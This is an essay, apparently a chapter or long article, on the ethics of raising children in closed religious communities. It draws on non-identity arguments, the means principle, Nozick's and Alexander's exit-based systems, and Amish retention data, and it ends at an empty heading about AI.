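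Applying a rule to someone can make her worse off even if the rule was written before she was born. Suppose the settlement's founding charter bans secular schooling. A member in 2300 can't complain that the charter made her worse off, because without it she would almost certainly never have existed. But she can complain about the teacher who applied it to her, because she would have existed whatever the teacher did. Parfit draws a similar contrast between a risky energy policy, which changes who will live two centuries later, and a lazy technician who fails to check a tank of nuclear waste. The same people would be born whether or not the technician did his job, so the people injured by the leak are worse off because of him.

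An elder might answer that the birth and the upbringing were one choice. Roberts allows that having a baby and then treating it in a certain way can count as a single complex choice. The elder could then say that the community offered this girl a strict life or no life, and that the strict life was no worse for her. Some of the philosopher David Heyd's writing suggests a stronger defence. On this view, parents who could have declined to create a child do not make things worse for her by creating her with a poor life, even if they could have given the same child a better one.

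That can't be right about what happens after she is conceived. Her parents may have planned her schooling before then, and a different plan might have led them to have a different child. But they carry out the plan when she is five, and by then "no life" is no longer an alternative, so the community's choices about her are between B and D.

### Benefits to people who might have existed

Parfit thought the mistake lay in the narrow person-affecting principles. In his late paper he argues that causing someone to exist with a good life gives her an "existential benefit", even though not existing would not have been worse for her. He supports this with the opposite case. If someone causes Sam to exist and suffer for fifty years, that is surely bad for Sam, even though Sam would not have existed to enjoy the alternative. Parfit sees no good reason to accept existential harms but deny existential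 benefits.

On his wide principle, an outcome is worse in one way if it benefits people less than the other outcome would have, even if the two outcomes contain different people. This makes C better than B, because lives at 100 are better for the people who live them than lives at 60 are.

The wide principle does less to settle whether the community should exist. Parfit's final version counts both how much an outcome benefits people together and how much it benefits each person. B is better than A by 60,000 on the first count, but the comparison on the second is unclear. Masny (2019), in *On Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle*, takes the second test to require that everyone in the better outcome have a better life than everyone in the other. A fails this test because the outsiders are at 100 in both outcomes. Masny thinks the test needs revising for unequal outcomes, which Parfit,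 who left his draft unfinished, never discussed in detail.

Masny also argues that the principle fails to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit preferred a million people at level 1,000 to a hundred billion at level 1, because the first group's lives are each a thousand times better while the second group's total is only a hundred times greater. But if the second group were large enough, its total would be a million times greater, and it is hard to see why the first group should still be preferred.

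Even where the wide principle gives a clear ranking, bringing about the lower-ranked outcome isn't necessarily wrong. Parfit compares Clare, who could have a child who would live to eighty if she waited two months, with Sarah, whose children would die at forty however long she waited. Each has a child now who will die at forty with a life well worth living. Most people think that Clare should have waited and that Sarah did nothing wrong. A devout couple who would have had no children outside the settlement resemble Sarah. A couple who would have had just as many children outside look more like Clare, but Clare would lose almost nothing by waiting, while they would lose their church and perhaps their families by leaving. Parfit's own principle rules out making things much worse only where some other act would be worse for no one and have no other moral flaw. Leaving would be worse for the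 couple, so by that standard they may stay and have children.

### Harm without a comparison

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman argue that an act can harm someone without making her worse off. In Shiffrin's example, a benefactor drops gold bars from the sky and one hits a man on the head. He may be richer overall, but the blow still harmed him. Harman holds that an act harms a person if it causes her pain, disease, disability, early death or a similar bad state, even if she would not have existed otherwise. On these accounts, founding a community could harm children who would never have been born without it.

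The accounts fit medicine better than schooling. A child with an untreated infection is in a bad state by anyone's standards, but a contented farmer who has never heard of algebra is in no pain, and his life at 60 may contain very little that is on Harman's list. Other philosophers say that creating a child whose welfare falls below some normal threshold harms her. That threshold would presumably be higher in a far richer world. An Amish upbringing that harms nobody today might then count as harmful only because the neighbours had become better off.

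There are deeper objections to explaining harm as a bad state. *Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints* points out that death is hard to explain this way, because someone who no longer exists is not in any state. The chapter prefers a comparative explanation, that death harms people by depriving them of the good life they would have had. Parfit objects to the whole approach using Sarah and Clare. Clare does to her child exactly what Sarah does to hers, so if Sarah does not wrongfully harm her child, harm can't explain what is wrong with Clare's choice. This seems correct about the two women, but some lives may still be so painful that creating them wrongs the child whatever the alternative. A community that knowingly bred a dreadful disease into its members could not excuse itself by saying that they would otherwise not exist.

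### Better than nothing and still wrong

The non-identity defence resembles an argument in business ethics. *Exploitation, Deontological Constraints, and Shareholder Theory* (Hughes 2019) discusses the non-worseness principle, which Alan Wertheimer named but did not endorse. Under this principle, dealing with someone can't be morally worse than not dealing with her if she gains from it, she consents, and no one else suffers. People use it to defend sweatshops, since an employer who is allowed to offer no job at all seems free to offer a bad one.

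Hughes thinks the principle has bizarre results in other cases. A man has no duty to begin a romance with a particular woman, but if he does, he may not neglect her, even if she knew what he was like and prefers being with him to being single. A dentist may turn a patient away, but he may not knowingly fit a shoddy crown, even if the patient agrees that it is better than none. Someone who takes on a role must meet its standards, even if he was free to decline it.

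Parenthood is a role of this kind. A couple may decide to have no children, but it doesn't follow that they may give a child they do have just any upbringing that is better than nothing. The principle wouldn't cover them in any case, because it requires consent and a baby hasn't consented. These points defeat the excuse that the child would otherwise not exist, but they don't show that a religious upbringing is shoddy work, and her parents may think it the most careful work they have ever done.

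In Kavka's best-known example, a couple sign a contract to conceive a child and hand him over at birth as a slave, in return for $50,000. His life will be hard but worth living, and he would never have existed without the contract. Kavka stipulates that the couple cannot later back out and free the boy. Almost everyone still thinks the couple act outrageously.

In *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation*, Rendall (2011) takes from Kavka two explanations of why it is wrong for parents to have a boy who will be a slave. The boy's life falls below a minimum that everyone should have, and his parents use their power over whether he exists to impose unfair terms on him. The terms would be unfair even if he would have agreed to slavery in exchange for being born, just as it is unfair for a doctor to overcharge a dying patient for an operation that saves her life. Parfit objected that people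 have no reason to complain about the violation of a right if they are glad of the act that violated it. But the patient can resent being overcharged even though she is glad she had the operation.

The unfair-price explanation is more useful for closed communities, since a life at 60 may be well above any reasonable minimum. It fits most devout parents badly, because they live by the same rules as their children, nobody pays them, and they believe that the child herself has the most to gain. It would fit elders who wanted more children mainly to work their land. It would also fit outsiders who paid couples to raise children in the settlement so that visitors could watch people farm with horses, even if all those children grew up glad to be alive.

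## Are people used as a means when a way of life is preserved?

Outsiders who pay for a living museum clearly have a use for the children who grow up in it. Most people who want a strict community to continue have other aims, and whether they use anyone depends on what those aims require. Suppose the critics are right that growing up in the settlement will leave Leah's newborn daughter, Naomi, at 60 instead of 100. The baseline is again the best upbringing now available, so she loses 40.

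We can test whether someone uses Naomi by asking whether that person's aim would still succeed if she lost nothing and everything else stayed the same, and then whether it would succeed if she weren't there at all. The gang leader who beats a shopkeeper needs the man to be there and to suffer. The hospital's builders would succeed even if the neighbours lost no sleep or didn't live there. Cases are difficult when someone needs the person to be there but doesn't need her to lose anything.

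### A parent who teaches for the child's sake

Leah teaches Naomi to pray because she believes that knowing God is the best thing that can happen to anyone. If the teaching did Naomi no harm, Leah would still have everything she wanted. Leah couldn't have this aim if Naomi didn't exist, but only because the aim is to benefit Naomi. A doctor also needs a patient in order to cure one, and nobody thinks that the cure uses the patient. Needing someone counts against an agent only if the agent needs that person for something beyond the person's own good.

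On the critics' assumption, Leah is making a serious mistake that leaves Naomi worse off. But Naomi's loss doesn't benefit Leah or anyone else, so it isn't a means. Similarly, a father who misreads a label and gives his son the wrong medicine makes his son worse off, and his fault is that he didn't read carefully enough. The means rule gives no grounds for objecting to Leah's teaching, so any objection has to appeal to what children are owed, such as true information.

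Real parents have mixed motives. Leah may also want grandchildren nearby, and she may worry that her neighbours will think less of her if her daughter leaves. These motives do not break the means rule as long as she believes that the settlement is best for Naomi. She would break it if she came to think that Naomi would do better elsewhere and kept her at home for the company.

### Elders who restrict schooling

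The settlement's elders want the community to survive, so they end school at fourteen and don't teach the outsiders' language, because young people who speak it well tend to move away. They would be delighted if Naomi could learn the language, do as well as anyone outside and still stay. They can therefore say that they need her to stay but don't need her to lose anything.

Bennett's terror bomber had a similar excuse, that he needed the civilians only to look dead, and it is no better when the elders use it. They deliberately keep Naomi from learning the language because her ignorance helps to keep her in the settlement, and that ignorance is a large part of what she loses. They also need young people like her to keep the community going, so her own good is not their only reason for keeping her there.

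The elders may sincerely believe Naomi loses nothing. If they think she would lose her soul by living outside, they don't knowingly make her worse off, so they don't break the means rule in its more exact form. An outsider who thinks she is worse off but pays for the school so that the community will last can't use this defence.

They might also say that the community's survival is for Naomi's sake, because a dying community can't give her friends or a congregation. Suppose that without the restrictions most of the young would leave, and a life among those who remained would be worth only 50. Then the restrictions leave Naomi 10 better off than she would be in a dying settlement, but still 40 worse off than with the upbringing available outside. The argument shows that the restrictions are good for people who will stay whatever happens, but the elders are trying to decide for Naomi whether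 she will be one of those people.

### Creating the next generation of members

The best-known defence of such policies concerns a language, not a religion. In "The Politics of Recognition" (1992), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor discusses Quebec's laws to keep French alive. French-speaking and immigrant families could not send their children to English-language schools, though English-speaking Canadians could. Businesses with more than fifty employees had to operate in French, and commercial signs had to be in French only.

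Taylor thinks the main purpose of these laws is to make sure that there will be people who want to speak French. He writes that such policies "actively seek to create members of the community". He thinks this purpose is left out if the laws are defended as a way of keeping French available, much as a city keeps a park for anyone who wants to walk in it.

Many liberals, including the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, think a state should treat its citizens fairly without endorsing any view of how to live. Taylor answers that a society may pursue a shared good, such as the survival of its culture, and still be liberal, provided it respects people who don't share the goal and protects fundamental rights such as life, liberty, free speech and the free practice of religion. He considers the freedom to choose the language of a shop sign less basic, so a state may restrict it for a strong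 reason.

Quebec's school law uses children as a means, since each child who grows up speaking French helps the language survive. But a pupil at a good French school in Montreal learns mathematics and science, and she can study English as well. If she is no worse off than she would be at an English school, the law doesn't break the means rule. The elders can't easily use this defence, because their policy works by limiting what pupils learn.

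The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *Multiculturalism*, the volume that contains Taylor's essay, objects that nobody can conserve a culture as if it were an endangered species. Unlike a species, a culture normally continues because the people who grow up in it are persuaded to carry it on. A state that guaranteed its survival would take away their freedom to say yes or no, which Habermas thinks they need to make a heritage their own. He accepts subsidies and a degree of self-government for minorities, because people's identities depend on their cultures, but he rejects any guarantee of survival. He applies this argument even to fairly closed groups such as the Amish.

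Part of this is a prediction, and very capable AI might prove it wrong. Elders who could use it to vet every book and conversation might keep a community going for centuries without convincing anybody who had a real alternative. The moral point would still apply, and the Amish accept a version of it. They baptise only people old enough to choose, because they think following Christ has to be voluntary. If elders make it practically impossible to refuse, baptism means less by the church's own standards.

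In *Identity, Authenticity, Survival*, another reply to Taylor, the philosopher K. Anthony Appiah argues that people who want their culture to survive want their own descendants to carry it on. Paying strangers to keep up French Canadian customs on a South Pacific island would not satisfy them. Likewise, the elders can't simply replace Naomi with a volunteer. Appiah doubts that people can pursue this aim while respecting those descendants' autonomy. He thinks parents should not get their way when a daughter resists an arranged marriage, and he sees no reason to give a whole generation more power over the next one.

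But Appiah thinks adults have to help form children's values, because children start with none, and adults can only do this by drawing on values of their own. He gives the state a role in protecting children's autonomy against their parents, churches and communities. He also sees a deep problem in the fact that adults can to some extent raise children who will want to keep the culture, because the children's later agreement then can't fully show that the adults respected them.

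The means rule helps with this problem because it doesn't forbid shaping in itself. Teaching Naomi the settlement's hymns helps the community last and also gives her something she may love. Keeping the outsiders' language from her helps it last by making it harder for her to live anywhere else. For each part of the curriculum, one can ask whether the elders would still choose it for her if the settlement's future were already secure.

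### An authority that wants variety

Imagine a government that shares none of the settlement's beliefs and thinks the people living there would do better outside. Most of the government's hundred billion citizens live much like one another, and it thinks the world would be worse if nobody ploughed with horses or rose before dawn to pray. So it pays for the settlement's school on condition that the curriculum doesn't change, and it keeps strangers away from the settlement.

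Variety can be useful, because people learn from each other's experiments and nobody knows for certain which way of life is best. MacAskill has argued that it may also be valuable in itself. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that grew out of his work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, compares two worlds with the same number of people. In one, everyone's life is excellent but very different from everyone else's. In the other, everyone is an exact copy of the happiest person in the varied world. The world of copies has higher total and average welfare and no inequality, so nearly all the standard theories that can compare the two rank it higher. MacAskill finds that world impoverished. He points out that most people who could live for an extraordinarily long time would not choose to relive their single best moment for ever, even if they could never get bored.

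On the saturation view, experiences come in kinds, and an experience adds less value the more very similar experiences there already are. As a simplified example, suppose that x units of welfare of one kind have a value of x/(x + 1), leaving aside any effect on neighbouring kinds. If a familiar kind already contains 3 units, one more raises its value from 0.75 to 0.8, a gain of 0.05. One unit of a kind that nobody had experienced before would add 0.5. Even a poorer experience of that new kind, worth only 0.6 units, would add 0.375, more than seven times as much as the better but familiar one.

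An authority that accepted this view could therefore have a reason to prefer that Naomi have a welfare of 60 in a rare way of life rather than 100 in a common one, though in practice the reason would probably be very weak. MacAskill suggests that value should hardly level off until there are astronomical numbers of near-copies. In anything like a normal world, his view would give nearly the same results as adding up welfare, and Naomi's loss of 40 would count almost in full. He also prefers to count experiences instead of whole lives. A view that counted lives could favour people with unusual lives over people with ordinary ones, even if those with ordinary lives were worse off.

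On this view, the loss itself has no value either. A person's level of welfare isn't part of what makes her experiences different in kind, so raising the welfare of people in a rare way of life is always an improvement if that way of life keeps its character. The government would get more of what it wants if Naomi lost nothing. But it still needs someone to live in the settlement, and it knowingly pays for the restrictions that leave her worse off. The non-identity defence doesn't apply, because Naomi already exists.

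The government could have most of the variety without making anyone worse off. Adults who know the alternatives could plough with horses for a decade, and some would happily do it for centuries. People in a rich world could also invent thousands of excellent ways of life that nobody has tried. In a reply to comments on the draft, MacAskill suggests that people who value variety might all prefer an arrangement under which different groups live very differently. Adults who agreed to this arrangement would have little reason to complain that others were using them.

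But volunteers can't supply the experience of growing up inside a single faith. A government that insists on preserving that experience needs a child to have it, and a young child can't consent. Still, there are so many other possible experiences that losing this one would leave only a small gap. The government is in a weaker position than the elders because it has other ways to get nearly all of what it values, and it can't say it believes Naomi loses nothing.

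The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from the world of copies to the varied one makes some people's lives worse and nobody's life better. MacAskill replies that the same objection would rule out valuing art or nature for its own sake. He also compares the world to a single life. Someone who chooses a varied life accepts many moments that are worse than the best she could have had, and it would be odd to object on behalf of those moments. He suggests that everyone may, morally, be part of one life.

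A defender of the means rule should reject this comparison. A woman who gives up some of her best moments for the sake of variety enjoys the variety herself, but Naomi doesn't get to live the hundred billion lives that hers contrasts with. Even someone who accepts MacAskill's ranking of outcomes can deny that a government may hold a child back to bring about a higher-ranked one.

The view has a further problem if it treats good and bad experiences in the same way. Once there is enough suffering of one kind, more of it would make the world hardly any worse, so a miserable pupil might count for little because so many others had been miserable in the same way. MacAskill regards how his view handles very bad worlds as the strongest argument against it, though he thinks these cases would arise only with astronomical numbers of near-copies.

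The Cosmos Institute's essay *Optimization and its Discontents* makes a different criticism, that variety creates value when people discover in their own lives what is worth caring about, and that a planner can't produce this by filling in a map of possible experiences. If so, a government that seals off the settlement removes much of what made its variety worth having. The members would still look different from everyone else, but would have little chance to discover anything by comparing their way of life with others.

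### An authority that leaves parents alone

Another government also thinks Naomi would do better outside. It leaves the settlement alone because it believes parents should raise their own children and doesn't trust officials with the power to take children away. This policy would work just as well if Naomi lost nothing, or if she had never been born. The government doesn't need her or her loss to achieve its aims, so it doesn't break the means rule.

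The hands-off government may look just like the one that wants variety. But if there were ten thousand settlements exactly like Naomi's, the government that wants variety would lose interest in hers, while the hands-off government would go on leaving it alone. This difference matters even if the government that wants variety spends nothing and merely fails to help Naomi because it prefers her where she is. McMahan's passer-by likewise doesn't touch the injured man, but she fails to help him because she wants his organs.

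The hands-off government still has to explain why it lets Naomi lose 40. Many people think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. In an example from Philippa Foot, a driver is hurrying to save five people from drowning. He may leave one person to drown somewhere else, but he may not run over someone who is trapped on the road, even though one person dies either way.

The American philosopher James Rachels doubted that this distinction matters in itself. In a 1975 article he described a man who drowns his six-year-old cousin in the bath for an inheritance. A second man goes in with the same plan, finds that his cousin has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. The second man seems just as bad as the first. But each man wanted his cousin dead, so the example mainly shows that merely letting something happen is no excuse for someone who wanted it to happen. The hands-off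 government differs from both men because it doesn't want Naomi to lose anything.

A government's power still weakens its excuse for not helping. A lifeguard who lets a child drown doesn't have the excuse of a bystander who can't swim. A government that knows which children would do better elsewhere, and could move them all tomorrow, is in a position a little like God's, and philosophers of religion have long argued about whether a good God could permit one person to suffer for the benefit of others.

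### What a good God could permit

Maitzen (2009), in *Ordinary Morality Implies Atheism*, defends a principle that several philosophers of religion accept. It holds that God permits undeserved and involuntary suffering only if it ultimately produces a net benefit for the sufferer. Maitzen bases this on Kant's rule against treating people merely as a means, which God would seem to break by permitting someone to suffer mainly for the benefit of others.

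Maitzen imagines that God lets Jack die in unbearable pain because nothing else would lead Jill, who has always ignored him, to send him a get-well card of her own free will. News of his suffering may also bring in donations for the hospital. Maitzen thinks this is still unfair to Jack, because the card doesn't come close to making up for the pain. He adds that a benefit can justify the suffering only if it comes from the suffering itself. A blissful afterlife might compensate Jack, but compensating someone for an injury doesn't justify it.

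According to Maitzen, Jordan's *Divine love and human suffering* (2004) argues that the principle would undermine the ordinary duty to prevent suffering. If all undeserved suffering benefits the sufferer, preventing it looks like preventing a painful vaccination that always does more good than harm. Jordan therefore advises believers to give up the principle. Maitzen keeps both the principle and the duty, and concludes that God does not exist.

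Critics reject an earlier step in this argument. *Does Ordinary Morality Imply Atheism?*, a reply to Maitzen, says the argument implausibly assumes that, other things being equal, nobody can have a duty to prevent an act that benefits its recipient overall. A bank, for example, should presumably stop a stranger from moving a customer's savings without permission, even into a better investment. *Ordinary morality does not imply atheism* (2018) objects that such arguments overlook merely potential suffering, which also affects what people ought to do.

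If Maitzen's principle applied to governments, they could permit a child's loss only if she gained from it overall. Naomi doesn't gain, so both the hands-off government and the one that wants variety would be acting wrongly. But the principle doesn't distinguish between two very different reasons for permitting a loss. God permits Jack's pain because the pain is useful. The hands-off government permits Naomi's loss because preventing it would take things away from other people, including her parents' freedom and every family's protection from officials. Her loss does nothing to secure those goods. The means rule forbids only the kind of permission God gives in Jack's case. This seems right, since people must sometimes be allowed not to rescue someone because of what the rescue would do to others.

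The British philosopher Richard Swinburne is more permissive than Maitzen. In *Providence and the Problem of Evil* (1998) he argues that someone who has given a person life and many other goods has a limited right to let that person suffer for the sake of others, as long as the person still benefits on balance. He thinks parents have a little of this right over their children, and God has much more. This might allow Leah to let Naomi miss some schooling for the settlement's sake. But the condition that the person benefits on balance is too easy to meet if being alive counts as a benefit, since even the enslaved boy in Kavka's example had a life worth living.

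The comparison with God fails at several points, and most of the differences favour leaving parents alone. God, as these philosophers understand him, can't be mistaken about what is good for Naomi, and he could improve her life without frightening her or breaking up her family. Even a very capable government might have the wrong theory of welfare, and its officials would have to act against Leah to help her daughter. Maitzen's argument also concerns suffering like Jack's, but Naomi may never suffer much, since a life at 60 can be happy. A government has a far stronger reason to overrule parents who refuse treatment for a child in pain than to overrule parents who don't teach algebra.

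Other facts about governments make their inaction harder to defend. The law gives parents much of their power and the police enforce it, so governments are rarely mere bystanders. Suppose that Naomi, at fourteen, walks to the nearest town and asks to stay there and go to school. If the police drive her home, the government has stopped her from avoiding her loss, so it can no longer say that it merely declined to interfere. It might still be able to justify returning her, for example if the people who took her in were dangerous.

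## Self-governing communities and the right to leave

If Naomi could leave the settlement whenever she wanted, and the police never drove her home, much of the case against her elders would disappear. The most common compromise relies on this freedom to leave. Many communities live side by side under their own rules, and a common authority with limited powers stops them from attacking each other or holding members who want to go. The elders keep their school and their Sabbath. Anyone who would be better off elsewhere can move, so over time most of those who remain should be better off staying.

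### Nozick's utopia of utopias

Robert Nozick worked out the best-known version in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He gives a long list of people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso and the Lubavitcher Rebbe, and asks readers to describe the one society that would be best for all of them. He finds it unbelievable that such a society exists. He concludes that "utopia will consist of utopias", in which people may found or join communities of any kind but may not impose them on anyone else.

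Nozick has another argument for readers who still think that one way of life is best for everybody. Planners know too little about human beings to design the best society, so it is better to let people try many communities and leave or change the ones they dislike. He compares this process to a filter. Communities that can't keep their members' loyalty shrink, other people copy the ones that flourish, and the communities that remain should get better.

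This only works if members can really leave. A community that lasts for centuries although anyone could leave has presumably offered its members something. If members can't leave, the communities that last will tend to be those that are good at keeping people in, and those may be poor places to live.

Nozick's common authority is libertarian, but the communities under it needn't be. They may restrict books and sexual behaviour, because people can agree to rules that no government could rightly force on them. A community also doesn't have to let members opt out of a particular rule while they stay. A kibbutz that shares all its income equally may refuse to let one family keep its own wages, since that would change what kind of place it is. By the same reasoning, a woman who wants a phone can move somewhere that allows them, but she can't insist on having one in the settlement.

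Nozick saw that it is fairer to tell a newcomer not to join than to tell an old member to leave, because the old member has built a life there. His remedy is a contract under which anyone who joins can demand compensation if the community later changes its rules, and can use the money to leave. This would suit a man who enters a monastery at forty. But Naomi never chose to join, so nobody could have told her not to, and she never negotiated any terms.

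The authority's main tasks are to stop communities from seizing each other's people and property, settle disputes between them, and enforce the right to leave. Nozick admits that this right raises complicated questions. A man who wants to leave may owe his community for an education it paid for on the understanding that he would use it there, or he may be abandoning his family. It is also unclear what he may take with him. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada refused to grant expelled members of a Hutterite colony a share of its assets, all of which were held in common. Abundance would make such a loss much easier to bear.

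On children, Nozick says only that somebody must make sure they know the range of alternatives. He adds that their community may think it important that they not know about a place of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away, and he leaves the conflict unresolved. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children*, children whose education has been badly neglected would be both uninformed about the alternatives and unprepared to live elsewhere, and state legislation would be one remedy.

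Legislation would fit awkwardly with Nozick's other views. He rejected compulsory information programmes for people who want to found or join a new community. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he held in a later book that a society may forcibly demand respect only for negative rights, which are rights not to be interfered with. A lesson about the outside world has to be provided by other people, so a right to one would not be a negative right. Kukathas would go further and do without the state, because he thinks people can achieve Nozick's utopia only outside one, according to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* But without a state, it is hard to see who would give Naomi the lesson.

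Nozick also believed that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery. He wrote that if everybody gave up their freedom by contract, the voluntary system would start again when the next generation came of age. That is less reassuring if people live very long lives, because a woman who promised at twenty never to leave her congregation might have to keep that promise for a thousand years.

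### Alexander's archipelago

In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes a similar system in which the central government does more. He begins with actions that harm nobody directly but change the setting in which others make choices, such as putting up cigarette advertisements or leaving an open box of doughnuts in the staff room. People who want to ban these actions can nearly always point to an indirect harm, and arguments about such harms never end. So Alexander imagines a wizard who reveals an empty archipelago and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians start one where only wholesome films are shown, and dieters start one without doughnuts.

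The wizard then sets up a united government, UniGov. Its army stops any community from invading another. UniGov also deals with harms that cross borders, such as carbon emissions, and blocks films, televisions and ideas that a community doesn't want to receive. It taxes parents who use one community's expensive schools and then move away to avoid paying for other people's children.

UniGov's most important task concerns children. Alexander imagines a girl in the Christian community who is an atheist and a lesbian. She can walk into a UniGov embassy, ask for a free ticket, and be on another island the next day. He thinks this isn't nearly enough, because a mistreated child may not know that she can leave, or may feel that leaving would betray her family. UniGov therefore enforces strict laws on child-rearing. Every child also attends a class in which a UniGov representative describes the other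 communities, explains the basics about the world, and tells the children where to ask for a ticket. The capital accepts anyone who has no particular place to go.

Two of these tasks conflict. Each community decides how much it hears from outside, yet UniGov sends every child a teacher with a list of alternatives. Alexander is optimistic in imagining that the Christians would be proud of the archipelago and would not see UniGov as a group of atheists trying to steal their children. Parents who think the class endangers their daughter's soul would object much as the Amish fathers in Wisconsin objected to high school. The teacher also can't be neutral about everything, because telling the class how old the Earth is would contradict some of the parents.

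Alexander's enforcement is worse. If anyone puts the slightest pressure on the girl to stay, UniGov burns the city and salts the fields. He is presumably exaggerating, but even a milder collective punishment would give her a reason not to report her mother's pleading, because the report might ruin everyone she grew up with. It would be better to penalise only the adults who threaten or confine her, and to accept that no law can stop her mother from pleading with her.

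He himself has doubts about whether people would use their right to leave. Americans can simply drive to another state to live, and many threaten to move to Canada, but few ever move for political reasons. They have houses, jobs, friends and relatives where they are, and a member of a strict community may know almost no one outside it.

Alexander also hopes that the threat of departures would restrain oppressors, just as a factory owner who keeps losing workers has to treat the rest better. The threat would be less effective in a world where machines do the work, because the elders would not need any particular person's labour, though they would still want a congregation.

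### Walls between communities

In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) examines how a system of this kind could fail. He borrows his framework from an essay by the economist Robin Hanson, who divides the problems of any utopia into its garden (how members live together), its wall (how they deal with outsiders) and its world (the larger system of government they belong to).

Ramsahoye turns the garden and the wall into two scales. Cultural integrity is how well a community keeps its way of life as children grow up and newcomers arrive. Permeability is how easily people and ideas cross its borders. Each can be high or low, which gives four outcomes.

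| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| **High cultural integrity** | Enclosure: communities keep their character, but members can't leave | Meta-utopia: distinct communities last while people and ideas move between them |
| **Low cultural integrity** | Collapse: communities lose their character, and no outside influence revives them | Takeover: one culture spreads everywhere |

Ramsahoye hopes for meta-utopia. The main difficulty, described in a part of the article by Aaron Aggarwal, is that defences against takeover can also enclose people. A community that filters messages and closes its borders protects its culture but also traps its members and silences its dissenters. Aggarwal leaves open whether defences can be selective enough to prevent both takeover and enclosure.

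The problem is easier than it looks because permeability covers several things that can vary separately. A convent may admit few visitors and still let any nun leave. A settlement could block advertisements and propaganda but let a girl ask a librarian in the next town any question. Such defences would keep out most of what threatens to overwhelm a small culture without trapping anyone. The elders might object, however, that they fear the librarian's answers most.

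The most disturbing possibility Ramsahoye raises is that advanced technology might let rulers produce members whose values give them no desire to leave. No one would then come to a UniGov embassy seeking to leave, and the rulers could cite this as proof that everyone was content. At a minimum, Ramsahoye wants legal protection for leaving and entering communities and a way to found new ones. He would also allow targeted, non-violent intervention against rulers who use the principle of non-interference to trap their own people.

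### People who most need to leave

Okin's *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) challenges liberals who rely on exit to protect members of illiberal groups. She argues that a formal right to leave may be of little use in practice, often least of all to the women and girls who most need it. In many patriarchal communities, girls get less schooling than their brothers and marry earlier, with less say in whom they marry, which makes it harder for them to support themselves elsewhere. They also learn to judge themselves by how well they serve their families, so they may never see leaving as something a decent woman could do.

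This also weakens her position if she stays. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the possibility of leaving can give members' complaints more force. Elders have less reason to listen to a woman when they know she has nowhere to go, so she has less chance of changing the rules that make her want to leave.

The pattern is different among the ultra-Orthodox in Israel, where far more girls than boys take school-leaving examinations. A boy there may be worse prepared for life outside than his sister, though she may find it harder to leave once she has children. But Okin's argument doesn't depend on every community treating girls worse. An upbringing that leaves someone worse off than she would be outside can also take away the confidence and skills she would need to leave, which makes the right to leave least useful as a remedy for the worst upbringings.

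The timing of a right to leave also matters. If Leah receives it only at forty, it does nothing for her, because by then she would be worse off outside than in the settlement. She lacks the preparation that would have made the right valuable.

Leaving can also hurt people who are right to leave. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022) raises the concern that relying on exit may add to the financial and emotional distress of already vulnerable members. Melvin Mullet, who grew up in an Amish settlement in Michigan and left, told an interviewer years later that he missed the closeness of a community where everybody helps when something happens to a family. Amish America's *Can Amish leave and come back?*, which reports the interview, also describes a man who did go back.

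### How many people leave

The Amish offer some of the best evidence on leaving, because each young person has to decide whether to join the church, usually in the late teens or early twenties. As Amish America's *5 Reasons Why People Leave the Amish* explains, leaving has different consequences before and after baptism. Many congregations will shun a baptised member who leaves, because she has broken a vow to the church that someone who declines baptism never made.

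Fewer than 6 per cent of children in the more traditional Amish groups leave, compared with about half in the most progressive ones, according to *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*, a news report reposted by MAP Ministry. In it, the sociologist Donald Kraybill explained that traditional Amish tend to live in more secluded places and that their restrictions can make the outside world seem distant and intimidating. Progressive Amish already live much like members of related churches that allow cars, so leaving is a smaller change for their children.

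Kraybill's explanation suggests that any archipelago of self-governing communities could make the right to leave worth more by including places similar to the ones people might leave. A girl from the strictest settlement may never move to a huge city whose customs are foreign to her, but she might move to a village that keeps her hymns and dialect and has a better school.

A low rate of leaving is still difficult to interpret. Two settlements might each lose 5 per cent of their young people. In Eastfield, everyone spends a year in the city at eighteen, so the low rate is good evidence that most people want to be there. In Westfield, nobody under thirty has ever spoken to an outsider, so the same rate is very little evidence of what people would want if they knew more.

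In Kraybill's comparison, the groups with the most contact with outsiders lose the most children, which looks bad for meta-utopia. But the settlement in Geauga County, Ohio, shows that a church can change without losing its members. The proportion of adult children who left the church there fell from about 30 per cent to 5 per cent over the cohorts born between 1928 and 1967. Most of the men there have moved from farming to waged work, and this did not increase the rate of leaving, although it apparently did in Lancaster, Pennsylvania.

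Family ties matter too. Members of a congregation in Holmes County, Ohio, were less likely to leave if they worked nearby or if their parents or adult children belonged to it. Having young children at home made no clear difference. Some who left may have joined another Amish congregation, so these results do not directly measure loss of faith. They still fit Alexander's suspicion that people stay where their relatives are.

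Outside such communities, changing religion is common in many countries. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025, from surveys in 36 countries, that half of South Korean adults and 28 per cent of American adults no longer identified with the religion of their childhood. In Israel the figure was 5 per cent or less, but this doesn't show how many people leave strict communities, because an ultra-Orthodox man who becomes a secular Jew still counts as Jewish. Pew's American survey of 2023–24 suggests that only about half of those raised as Latter-day Saints still belong to that church, although its members attend services more often than those of any other major religious group in the country. A demanding faith can survive among people who know the alternatives, but many of those raised in it may leave.

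Whether a closed community could survive such losses depends mainly on family size. The Amish can't rely on converts. Amish America's *Study: Only 154 People Have Joined the Amish in Nearly a Century* gives their population as 410,955 in 2025, and even if the study missed some converts, the number is clearly tiny. Religion Watch's *Findings & Footnotes* attributes their expected growth to large families and high retention. Suppose each couple raises six children and all those who stay marry within the church. If 6 per cent leave, the next generation is about 2.8 times the size of the last. If half leave, it is still 1.5 times the size. The community shrinks only if more than two-thirds leave. A real right to leave would be a much greater threat to a community with small families.

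### How AI could make leaving rarer

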